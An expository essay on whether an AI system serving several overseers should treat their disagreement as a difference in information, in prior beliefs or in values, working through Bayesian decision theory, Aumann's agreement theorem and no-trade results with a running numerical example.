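# Should AI systems treat human disagreement as differing priors or as differing values?

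## Three reasons two people can disagree: information, priors and values

People who disagree about what to do may know different things, may have started with different expectations about how the world works, or may want different things. Decision theorists call these differences in information, in prior beliefs (priors) and in values. The distinction matters for AI because a system may answer to several people at once, or learn how to behave from the judgments of many, and those people will not always agree. Someone who lacks a fact needs to be told it, but repeating the facts will not help someone who already has them all and cares about something else.

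Disagreement caused by missing information is easier to handle, at least in principle, because somebody can supply the information. When people have seen the same evidence and still disagree, it is harder for an AI to decide whether to treat them as having different priors or different values. The theory on this question comes mostly from economics, statistics and philosophy, and much of it is decades old.

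### States, outcomes and acts

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* contains the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty. A state of the world is a way things might be that the person choosing can't control and is unsure about. An outcome is a good or bad result that the person cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the act of going for a walk without an umbrella yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. The theory therefore separates beliefs, which are about states, from desires, which are about outcomes.

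A probability function records the beliefs. It gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A utility function records the desires, with a number for how much the person values each outcome. It serves here as the formal stand-in for "values". Subjective expected utility combines the two:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

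Under subjective expected utility theory, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. The year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, so its expected utility is 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way, so the person should choose the boat. The theory is called "subjective" because the probabilities and utilities are both the person's own.

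One way to measure a person's utilities is with gambles. Suppose that, of three holidays, someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on that person's utility scale. But the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the method gives no way to compare one person's units with another's. That comparison requires further assumptions, which is a practical difficulty for an AI that has to weigh several people's wishes against each other.

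### Priors, evidence and the common prior assumption

A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before taking account of a given body of evidence. The posterior is what the person holds after updating on that evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The person drops every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they again add to 1. Philosophers call this conditionalization. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to the evidence in question, so the posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next.

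Bayes' rule does not determine which prior a person should start with. Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Whether this should make them more confident that the next raven will be black depends on their prior, and under some coherent priors it should not. Bayesians disagree about which priors are permissible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which roughly means that people spread their confidence evenly unless they have a reason not to.

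Two examples show why priors matter. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann describes two people who know nothing about a coin's bias and treat every bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and now gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss; the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In an example from Lipman's *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (2003), one person also gives a proposition a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3, but these numbers are their priors. Neither has any private information to share, so they continue to disagree.

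The common prior assumption rules out Lipman's pair and allows Aumann's. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, states it as the assumption that everyone has the same prior over the same set of possible states. Lipman states it in terms of present beliefs. There must be a single probability distribution P that gives positive probability to every piece of information anyone might receive, and each person's current probability for any event A must equal P(A given what that person has learned). People who satisfy the assumption can still hold different posteriors, but only because they have different information. Economists also call the assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who defended it, as Aumann did.

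The common prior assumption is about where beliefs start. It is stronger than the claim that people should respond to shared evidence. That claim is about how beliefs change, and most Bayesians accept it. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, lists "Shared Prior" and updating by conditionalization as separate premises. The two together yield the strong thesis that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational degree of confidence, but neither does so alone. Two people who update correctly on the same evidence can still disagree if they started with different priors.

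### One refusal with three explanations

Ana and Ben are overseers of an AI system, meaning people whose instructions or judgments it should follow or learn from. The AI proposes an action worth +10 if it works and −L if it fails. Doing nothing is worth 0. Ana thinks the chance of failure is 5% and puts L at 100, so the action's expected value for her is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5. She approves the action, but Ben refuses.

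| | Chance of failure | L | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 100 | 9.5 − 5 = +4.5 |
| Ben, if his prior differs | 20% | 100 | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Ben, if his values differ | 5% | 250 | 9.5 − 12.5 = −3 |
| Ben, if he has seen a test | 5% before, 20% after | 100 | 8 − 20 = −12 |

The last row assumes a test that raises an alarm for 95% of the actions that would fail and 20% of those that would work. Ana and Ben both began at 5%, but only Ben saw the alarm go off. By Bayes' rule, his probability of failure is now 0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 20%.

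An AI observes only that Ben said no. If it assumes that he shares Ana's values, it will conclude that he puts the chance of failure above 9.1%, the point at which the action has zero expected value for someone with L = 100. If it assumes that he shares her beliefs, it will conclude that his L is above 190. Both conclusions fit the refusal, because many pairs of beliefs and utilities predict exactly the same choices. Economists call this the identification problem.

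A disagreement can also have more than one cause. Suppose Ben puts the chance of failure at 8% and L at 150. With his probability and Ana's L, the action would be worth +1.2. With his L and her probability, it would be worth +2. He would approve with either difference alone, but together they make the action worth −2.8, so he refuses. There is no good answer to whether Ben disagrees because of his beliefs or his values, and real disputes are probably more often like this than like the clean cases in the table.

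### What each diagnosis recommends

If Ben has seen the alarm and Ana has not, the AI should tell her about it. She will then move to 20% and refuse as well. The AI should pass on the test result itself, not just Ben's 20%. In Aumann's coin example, one toss that lands heads leads to a probability of 2/3, and so do four tosses with three heads, so a listener who hears only "2/3" cannot tell how much evidence lies behind it.

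If the difference lies in their priors, showing both people the alarm does not make them agree. Ana goes from 5% to 20%, and Ben goes from 20% to about 54%. Each has responded correctly to the same evidence. Aumann accepts this in general, writing that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences in priors are "innate". The AI then needs a way to act while the two still disagree about the facts.

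New evidence can still help. If Ana and Ben run the test again and no alarm sounds, her estimate falls to 0.3% and his to 1.5%. Their estimates still differ by nearly a factor of five, but the action is now worth about +8.3 to Ben, so he approves. Aumann recalls that Savage liked to point out that enough observations bring all "reasonable" priors to similar conclusions. But many decisions must be made before that many observations are available.

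If two people differ in values, the AI's task is to find a fair compromise between their aims. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Pamela Robinson (2023) considers how an imaginary all-purpose AI decision-maker should handle disagreement. Disagreements about ordinary facts usually call for what Robinson calls an epistemic solution, which uses people's opinions as evidence about the truth. Disagreements in preference call for a compromise, because there is no truth for the opinions to be evidence of. Robinson does not distinguish between factual disagreements that come from different information and those that come from different priors. The distinction matters for an AI because sharing evidence reliably resolves only the first kind.

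It can be hard to tell a difference in priors from a difference in information. Lipman studied finite models in which people's priors differ but rule out the same states. He proved that for any number N, another model with a common prior and differences in private information reproduces what everyone believes, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on up to N levels. The private information in these models is quite contrived. Still, an AI that only interviews Ana and Ben about their beliefs could never rule out a common prior. It would have to look at the evidence each of them holds.

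### When a value might be a belief

So far values have looked like tastes. Aumann treats them that way when he explains why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. He argues that a person can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what to like. This argument works well for holidays but less well for morality, where people do ask for advice, give reasons and sometimes conclude that they were wrong.

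Robinson gives an example of the difficulty. Emma thinks that she and Fred should give up their holidays and donate the money, because people with means have a strong obligation to help those in need. Fred thinks there is no such obligation. They want the holidays equally, and only if taking them is morally permissible. Their desires match, but they disagree about whether a moral claim is true. If there are moral facts, that looks a good deal like a disagreement in belief.

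Ben's L of 250 can be read the same way. It might express how much he would hate a failure, or it might be his estimate of how wrong it would be to let one happen, in which case Ana's 100 is a rival estimate of the same quantity. The AI's decision can depend on which reading it adopts, even though Ana's and Ben's numbers stay the same. An AI that treated the numbers as rival estimates and gave each even odds would use an average L of 175. At a 5% chance of failure the action comes out at +0.75, so the AI would go ahead. An AI that treated the numbers as how much each person would hate a failure, and looked for a compromise both could accept, might well leave the action alone.

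Robinson assumes that moral facts exist and concedes that if they don't, compromise may be the only approach that makes sense. Robinson argues that compromise may be right even if they do, and that the choice should depend on which approach risks the worse moral mistakes. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that an AI can in practice only follow people's beliefs about value, whether or not moral facts exist, and that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which of Ben's convictions the AI may correct and which call for compromise, and psychology alone will not settle that.

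### Two opposite errors

An AI that gets this wrong can override a value as if it were a mistake. In Robinson's example, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, and the AI would be wrong to send them skiing on the ground that skiing is superior. The same error is harder to spot in Ben's case. Suppose his L is 250 and the AI assumes 100. It attributes his refusal to overestimating the risk, notes that the true figure is 5%, and concludes that he would approve if he knew better. One aim for AI that Gabriel discusses is to do what people would want if they were rational and informed. By the AI's calculation, going ahead meets that aim, but Ben was already informed, and by his own values the action is worth −3.

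An AI can also defer to a mistake as if it were a value. Suppose Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. Robinson sees no reason for an AI that knows the cinema is closed to honour Alice's view by sending them there. Gabriel notes that people also choose things that harm them because they do not know the consequences. An AI that treats every choice as an expression of preference will help them harm themselves.

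In Ben's case, this error can also affect later decisions. Suppose he shares Ana's L of 100 but has misread a report and believes the risk is 20%. The AI assumes he believes it is 5%, as Ana does, so it infers from his refusal that his L is above 190. Later it considers a similar action with a 6% failure rate, which Ben has read correctly. The action is worth +3.4 to him, but the AI never proposes it because it relies on the L it inferred. Ben would probably notice if the AI acted against his refusal, but he is much less likely to notice this mistake, because he sees only an AI being careful on his behalf.

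## What follows if people share a prior: the agreement and no-trade theorems

If Ana and Ben share a prior, any difference between their probabilities must come from what each of them has seen. In the paper with the coin example, Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. A later no-trade theorem shows that, under some further conditions, people who share a prior will not bet against each other on the basis of private information.

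But people do openly disagree and bet, and many economists and philosophers have taken this as evidence that priors differ. Whether it is good evidence depends on the theorems' other assumptions.

### Information partitions and common knowledge

Economists represent what a person knows by dividing the possible states of the world into cells. The person knows which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is true. This division is called the person's information partition.

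Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a new action. There are four equally likely states, and the action fails in states 1 and 4. Ana can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Ben can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The true state is 1. Ana knows that the state is 1 or 2, so she gives failure a probability of 1/2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives failure a probability of 1/3.

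Ana and Ben can each work out the other's probability. Ben's would be 1/3 in both state 1 and state 2, so Ana knows it. Ana's would be 1/2 in every state, so Ben knows hers. Their probabilities can differ without contradicting the theorem because Ben's is not common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the state could be 3, and in state 3 Ana could not rule out state 4, where Ben would be certain of failure. So Ben does not know that Ana knows his probability. Aumann gives this example to show that knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to guarantee agreement.

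A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true state by a series of steps, each between two states that either Ana or Ben cannot tell apart. Ben cannot tell state 1 from state 3, and Ana cannot tell state 3 from state 4. Ben's probability is not 1/3 in state 4, so in state 1 it is not common knowledge that his probability is 1/3.

### The agreement theorem

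Let P be the common prior and A an event. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for A is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. The theorem is that q₁ = q₂.

The proof is short. Let R be the set of all states that the moves reach. R is made up of whole cells of Ana's partition, because reaching one state in a cell means reaching the rest of it. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it equals q₁ in every one of those cells. For each cell C in R, therefore:

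P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C)

Adding these equations over all her cells in R gives P(A and R) = q₁ × P(R), so q₁ = P(A given R). R is also made up of whole cells of Ben's partition, so the same steps give q₂ = P(A given R), and therefore q₁ = q₂.

The last step relies on the common prior. If Ana and Ben had different priors, q₁ would be her prior probability of A given R and q₂ would be his, so the two could differ.

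The theorem concerns probabilities, and it extends to decisions only if people follow the same rule for turning evidence into action. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, retell a story about two detectives who trained at the same police school, so that the same clues would lead them to the same arrest. They investigate a murder separately, meet the night before the deadline and tell each other only whom they plan to arrest. If their plans become common knowledge, both must be planning to arrest the same person. People with different values don't follow the same rule. Ana and Ben could agree that the original action has a 5% chance of failure, and Ben would still refuse it if a failure meant a loss of 250 for him. When people share a prior and meet the theorem's other conditions, an open disagreement about what to do can persist only because their values differ.

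### How an exchange of numbers leads to agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben now take turns to announce their probabilities that the new action will fail.

| Step | Announcement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say 1/2 in every state |
| 2 | Ben: 1/3 | State 4, in which he would have said 1 |
| 3 | Ana: 1/2 | State 3, in which she would now have said 0 |
| 4 | Ben: 1/2 | Nothing more, and they agree |

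The third step is odd because Ben changes his mind when Ana only repeats her number. Ana learned nothing when Ben said 1/3, because she had already ruled out state 4. But if the state had been 3, his announcement would have let her rule out state 4 and conclude that the action would work, and she would have dropped to 0. By staying at 1/2, she shows him that the state is not 3, which leaves him with states 1 and 2.

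Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that exchanges like this always end in agreement when the number of states is finite. Every announcement that tells the listener something new splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, and with finitely many states, only finitely many splits are possible. Eventually each person can predict everything the other will say. Their probabilities are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

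Two people who share a prior can take many steps to reach agreement. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show how to construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree on the next. If n is large, an observer would probably conclude well before then that the two will never agree.

People can also agree without having used all their information. Suppose Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Whatever they see, each gives a probability of 1/2, so they agree at once. If they had described their coins instead, they would have known the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, and a small change to the example suggests why. If Ben's coin lands heads 60% of the time, Ana will say 60% after seeing heads and 40% after seeing tails, so Ben can tell from her answer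 how her coin landed.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who both start by assigning a 75% probability to a false proposition. They run separate experiments and report probabilities of 86% and 71%. After revising these in light of each other's reports, they agree on 78%, which is further from the truth than where they started, even though neither made a mistake.

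### Why an offer to bet is evidence

Suppose a grain trader receives a private report on the crop. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions the report gives no reason to trade. The traders must have a common prior, and none of them can like risk for its own sake. Their starting allocation must be efficient, meaning that before the report arrived, no trade could have made one of them better off without making another worse off. It must also be common knowledge, when they trade, that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing. Any trade that meets these conditions leaves every trader exactly as well off, by that trader's own estimate, as not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, they do not trade at all.

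The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the news could make it common knowledge that everyone wanted to make a certain trade. The traders could then have signed a contract in advance to make that trade whenever such news arrived. That contract would have improved on the starting allocation, which contradicts the assumption that no such improvement was possible.

If the initial allocation is efficient, people have no ordinary reason to trade, such as buying insurance. They would trade only in the hope of getting the better side of a bet, and the other person's willingness to bet suggests that he or she may know something that makes it a bad one to take. Suppose Kim bets Lee a dollar that the harvest will be good. The table uses Milgrom and Stokey's numbers and gives the shared prior probability of each combination of a weather reading and a harvest.

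| Reading | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Kim cannot tell reading 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Lee cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The true reading is 3. Kim knows that it is 3 or 4 and gives a good harvest a probability of 2/3. Lee knows that it is 2 or 3 and gives a bad harvest a probability of 2/3. Each therefore expects to gain from the bet.

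Now suppose Kim and Lee each take the other's reasoning into account. Lee would recognise reading 1, which favours Kim, and refuse to bet. If Kim knew only that the reading was 1 or 2, Lee's acceptance would mean it was 2, where a bad harvest is three times as likely as a good one, so Kim would refuse. By the same reasoning, Lee would refuse on learning that the reading was 4 or 5. Kim, who knows that the reading is 3 or 4, can therefore infer that Lee will accept only if it is 3. The bet is even at reading 3, so Kim has nothing to gain and would refuse it if even slightly averse to risk.

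Kim has to reason through several layers to reach that conclusion. A trader who asked only whether Lee would accept, given what Lee knows, would find that Lee accepts at readings 3 and 4, conclude that the acceptance gave no new information, and take the bet.

### When both sides would take the bet

Now suppose Ana puts the chance of failure at 5% and Ben puts it at 20% because their priors differ. Ana offers Ben a ticket that pays 100 if the action fails, at a price of 10. The ticket is worth 5 by her probability and 20 by his, so she expects to gain 5 by selling it and he expects to gain 10 by buying it. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade, because neither has private information.

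This illustrates a general result, the converse of the no-trade theorem. In a finite model where people care only about expected winnings, a bet is acceptable if the payments need no outside money, everyone, whatever they have learned, expects at least to break even, and at least one person expects to gain in some case. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) states that an acceptable bet exists exactly when there is no common prior. Stephen Morris first proved this in a 1991 thesis. Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly established much the same result the year before, Yossi Feinberg found it independently in 1996, and Dov Samet later gave a geometric proof.

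Samet's idea is geometric. Without private information, Ana's and Ben's beliefs are two points on a line, at 5% and 20%, and any ticket price between 5 and 20 separates them. With private information, each person has a region of priors that would produce the posteriors he or she might hold. Any point in both regions is a common prior. If the regions do not overlap, a flat surface fits between them, and the numbers that describe it are the payments of a bet that both would accept.

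The result holds for all finite models but only some infinite ones. Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, extended it to certain infinite models and gave an example in which it fails. If people's priors nearly match, they can agree only to bets with small expected gains. Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, defines a distance δ between a group's beliefs and a common prior, and shows that it can never be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain δ times the largest sum at stake.

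The ticket seems to distinguish the three explanations of Ben's refusal. If his prior differs from Ana's, they trade. If he has seen the alarm and she knows that he ran the test, she infers from his wish to buy at 10 that the alarm sounded. She then raises her probability of failure to 20%, which makes the ticket worth 20 to her, so she won't sell. If only his values differ, the ticket is worth 5 to both of them and he doesn't want it at 10. But this last inference assumes that Ben values money equally whether or not the action fails, and someone who dreads a failure may not.

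People with different priors do not always keep betting, either. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem requires only what they call concordant beliefs, rather than a full common prior. Beliefs are concordant, roughly, when people agree on how to interpret the news. Ana, who puts the chance of failure at 5%, and Ben, who puts it at 20%, have concordant beliefs if both accept that the alarm sounds for 95% of failing actions and 20% of working ones. If they dislike risk, they will buy and sell tickets before the test until neither wants to trade further. When the alarm then sounds in front of both of them, it multiplies each person's odds of failure by the same factor, 4.75, so they have no reason to trade again. Someone who began watching after those first trades would see no betting and might wrongly conclude that Ana and Ben shared a prior.

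Prices would still move, and Milgrom and Stokey show that an observer could work out the strength of the evidence from the change, even without knowing anything about Ana's and Ben's priors or values. Suppose the ticket that pays on failure had settled at 10 and a matching ticket that pays on success at 90. After the alarm, the ratio between the two prices also changes by a factor of 4.75, which takes the failure ticket to about 34.5. The original price of 10 depended on Ana's and Ben's priors, wealth and attitudes to risk, but the change in the ratio depends only on how strong the news was.

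### How much work common knowledge does

Another test for a common prior involves no money. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, retells Samet's illustration of it. Someone asks Eve what return she expects on a share, asks Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, asks Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. A second series follows the same pattern but starts with Adam. Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, proved that both series converge, and that a common prior exists exactly when they converge to the same value for every quantity one might ask about. In practice nobody can ask infinitely many questions, and a finite number may reveal very little.

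Lipman's result about finite levels of belief shows how little. The earlier pair, with priors of 2/3 and 1/3, could be disagreeing about whether an asset is worth 1 rather than 2. The owner gives a probability of 2/3 to its being worth 1, and so values it at 4/3. The buyer gives that a probability of 1/3, and so values the asset at 5/3. Both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2.

Lipman then builds a case with a common prior that looks the same from the outside. The simplest version amounts to four equally likely cards, two low and two high. The owner recognises only the second high card, the buyer recognises only the second low card, and neither can tell their other three cards apart. Someone draws the first low card. The owner knows it is one of two low cards or one high card, and so estimates 4/3. The buyer knows it is one of two high cards or one low card, and so estimates 5/3. Both estimates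 are the same as before.

The difference lies one level up. The owner assigns probability 1/3 to the second low card, in which case the buyer would know the asset was worth 1 and refuse. So if the buyer accepts, the owner can rule that card out. That leaves one low card and one high card, so the asset is worth exactly 3/2 to the owner and the gain disappears. Adding cards moves the difference to higher levels, and with 2ᴺ cards of each kind, it lies beyond level N.

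Economists already knew that people might see gains from trade if their priors differed, and also if those gains were not quite common knowledge. Lipman points out that these two findings are the same result.

Transcripts are no better as evidence than interviews. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the opening of a conversation between two rational people with a common prior, unless one person announces complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. One of their examples is the sequence 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. So an AI with a log of Ana and Ben repeating 5% and 20% to each other could not rule out a common prior.

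Lederman argues that people with a common prior can agree to disagree even when their probabilities are common knowledge. Aumann's model has one prior for all states, so people share a prior and it is common knowledge which one. Lederman thinks the usual case for common priors does not support the assumption of common knowledge. If rational people with the same evidence have the same beliefs, then rational people share a prior, but they might not know this about each other.

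In Lederman's first counterexample, there are six states, and two people, Evens and Odds, each give a probability that the state is an even number. The true state is 1, and both in fact have a prior that treats all six states as equally likely. Evens knows only which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the state, so she says 1/2 in every state. Odds knows only whether the state is among the first three or the last three. Among the first three, only 2 is even, so he says 1/3. Among the last three, the equal prior would lead him to say 2/3, but in those states he would have had a different prior that makes state 5 four times as likely as any other, so he would again say 1/3. Because each person's answer is the same in every state, it is common knowledge that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3.

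If Evens had been sure of Odds's prior, she could have inferred from his 1/3 that the state was in the first half, and their conversation would have gone much as Ana and Ben's did. But his number could have come from either prior, so she learns nothing from it. Aumann's proof fails at the step that averages Odds's number over all the reachable states, because two different priors produce that number across those states.

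A second example shows that knowing they share a prior does not help the two people if they lack common knowledge of which prior it is. It must also be common knowledge that people update by Bayes' rule, that their evidence is true, and that they know what they know. Lederman gives counterexamples for each of these assumptions.

These examples depend on carefully chosen numbers. If Odds's other prior had led him to say 0.34 instead of exactly 1/3, his announcement would have revealed which prior he had. Lederman admits that the small examples feel artificial, but replies that in real life people are usually unsure about a whole range of possible priors. That seems right, since few people could state their own prior about a new technology, let alone a colleague's. Real people therefore rarely satisfy the assumption that Lederman relaxes.

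### Does open disagreement show that priors differ?

In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris argued in 1995 that the common prior assumption must miss something important about the world. It implies that people could never disagree in public about anything, however different their information, but apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman's own examples are scientists who have debated a theory for decades and jurors who have discussed a long trial. They seem to know each other's opinions about as well as anyone could, and they still disagree.

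The same inference is common in discussions of trade. Hellman quotes Nau's remark that differences in information alone cannot explain why large stock exchanges exist. Different priors could explain it, but the theorems show only that at least one of their assumptions has failed, and the common prior is one of several.

One alternative is that somebody is irrational. Aumann took this view in 1976. He conceded that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities, but he did not regard that as conclusive against common priors, because even they may suspect each other of systematic biases. The suspicion alone can sustain a disagreement. If Ana thinks that Ben overreacts to alarms, she can hear his 20% and keep her own estimate, even if he has made no mistake. Lederman sets the charge of irrationality aside because the scientists and jurors are meant to represent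 the best that human beings can do with evidence, and if they are not rational, it is hard to think of anyone who is.

People can also have rational reasons to trade that don't depend on different priors. They sell shares because they need cash for a house, and farmers sell grain in advance to avoid the risk of a fall in price. Milgrom and Stokey exclude such motives when they assume an efficient starting allocation, so these trades do not count against a common prior. Ben might even buy Ana's ticket while agreeing with her that the chance of failure is 5%. If money would be worth a little more than twice as much to him after a failure, the ticket is good insurance at 10. When some people in a market are trading for cash or insurance, a willing buyer is no longer clear evidence of bad news, so people with private information can trade too. How much of the actual volume of trading these motives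 explain is an empirical question.

The remaining alternative is that people lack common knowledge. Lederman finds this reply more promising than the claim that people are irrational, but notes that many people who work on the subject think common knowledge is everywhere. Two people having a long conversation in a room probably come close to it, but traders in an anonymous market do not. Reaching agreement also takes a lot of calculation, although the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that computational complexity is not a major barrier.

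Stated disagreement is in one respect better evidence of different priors than trade is, because people also trade to raise cash or buy insurance. It is still weaker evidence than the theorems first suggest, because the speakers may distrust each other's reasoning or be unsure of each other's priors.

Common knowledge isn't needed if people compare the evidence itself. If Ana and Ben still say 5% and 20% after showing each other everything they have seen, then either their priors differ or one of them has made a mistake, whatever they believe about each other. It is hard to be sure they have shown each other everything, because much of what an experienced person knows comes from years of cases that nobody wrote down.

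## Whether rational people must share a prior

Suppose Ana's 5% and Ben's 20% come from different priors. If rational people must share a prior, then Ana or Ben, or both, made an error, and an AI that answers to both could reasonably try to find and correct it. If rational people can start from different priors, there may be no error.

### Same information, same probabilities

The assumption entered economics as a way to handle games in which the players are unsure about basic things such as each other's payoffs, options or information. Harsanyi studied these games in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, a three-part paper from 1967 and 1968. Each player assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Harsanyi called a game consistent if everyone's probabilities could come from a common prior, or "basic probability distribution". In Part III he showed that a consistent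 game has essentially only one such distribution, and argued that analysts should treat games as consistent unless they have special reasons not to.

That is advice about modelling, but Harsanyi also made a claim about rationality, which Aumann credited to him in 1976. In his own 1987 version, Aumann wrote that people who have always received precisely the same information have "no rational basis" for holding different probabilities.

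Because of the word "always", the claim only rules out a difference that would remain if Ana and Ben had shared a whole life's experience. They have had different teachers and careers, so it does not imply that they should agree after an afternoon comparing notes on one action. No two people have ever shared that much, which makes the claim very hard to test. It also nearly restates the common prior assumption, so someone who thinks that rational priors can differ already denies it and needs a further reason to change their mind.

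Aumann also observes that people criticise each other for wishful thinking, which would be odd if every probability were as good as any other. This shows that some ways of arriving at a probability are bad, but more than one probability could still be good. Ben's 20% may have nothing to do with what he hopes will happen.

Aumann's other reason is practical. Without common priors, he argues, models of games predict very little. He illustrates this with a game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. The players, Kim and Lee, each have one safe option and two risky ones, heads and tails. If both play safe, Lee pays Kim 1. If both take a risk, Kim wins 9 when their choices match and loses 9 when they don't. A player who takes a risk while the other plays safe loses 2. Rational players with a common prior will both play safe. But if Kim thinks the chance of a match is 2/3 and Lee thinks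 it is 1/3, each expects to win 3 when both take a risk, even though their winnings must add up to zero. Switching to the safe option would get either of them only 2, so both take the risk.

Aumann thinks this result hides the conflict of interests that game theory is supposed to study. But the result is less strange than it looks, because Ana and Ben also both expected to gain from their ticket. Hellman also disputes the common complaint that "anything can happen" once economists drop the assumption. Even if the complaint were fair, Kim would have no reason to change her probabilities just because economists find it hard to predict what she will do.

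### Why tastes may be personal and probabilities may not

In Savage's theory, a person's probabilities and utilities both come from their own preferences between acts. Aumann therefore asks why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. Morris (1995) takes up the question in almost the same words in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*.

Aumann points out that people can ask an expert about probabilities but not about tastes. He also wonders whether Savage might have accepted common priors, since Savage wrote that he would welcome any further standards of reasonable judgment that others could suggest. Aumann suggests the standard that people who dislike risk and have exactly the same information will never bet against each other when it is common knowledge that everyone is rational. He says only that it is "just possible" that Savage would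 have agreed. The suggestion adds little to the argument, because people with the same information and different priors are the ones who would want to bet, and anyone who accepts their priors as rational will accept their bets too.

Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, agrees with Morris that most defences of the common prior assumption are pragmatic. One such defence is that an economist who is free to choose everyone's priors can explain any behaviour. Hédoin replies that the same is true of an economist who is free to choose everyone's tastes. If someone buys an expensive insurance policy, saying that they expected a fire is no more ad hoc than saying that they hated risk. This seems right. Economists find it useful to treat differences in taste as basic and to explain away differences in probability, but an AI should not treat this habit as a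 finding about people.

### When was the prior stage?

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul asked when people are supposed to have held their priors and argued that neither possible answer supports Aumann's view.

One answer is that people actually held these priors at some earlier time, before they learned different things. The assumption is then a meaningful claim about the past. But Bayesian theory doesn't imply that people agreed at that time, and Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian". Aumann's model also requires people to have had probabilities for their own later choices, which is awkward for someone who expects to make those choices freely. A suitable moment is hard to find for Ana and Ben anyway, because they had already lived different lives by their first day at work and had no opinions about AI systems at birth.

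The other answer is that the model describes only what people believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The prior is then just notation for summarising these beliefs, and the prior stage never happened. Gul argues that, on this reading, it is unclear what someone who accepts common priors is agreeing to.

Aumann replied in the same year with a theorem, which Hédoin reports. In a model where people learn over time, they have a common prior if people with the same information have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Aumann added that the prior stage may be hypothetical, since theories built on axioms often rely on situations that never existed. If people did have different priors at some earlier time, the theorem implies that they already had different information, and that one could imagine a still earlier stage at which they agreed.

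Hédoin calls this defence "formal and even tautological", because its first premise restates the conclusion informally. He thinks the most charitable reading is that Aumann was describing how economists work, by looking for differences in information first. That is a sensible research policy, but it does not show that Ben is irrational if no such difference turns up. Aumann also wrote that there was no evidence or argument that people could knowingly have different priors. Hédoin finds this surprising and points to sports betting, although some bettors may have private information or just enjoy a bet.

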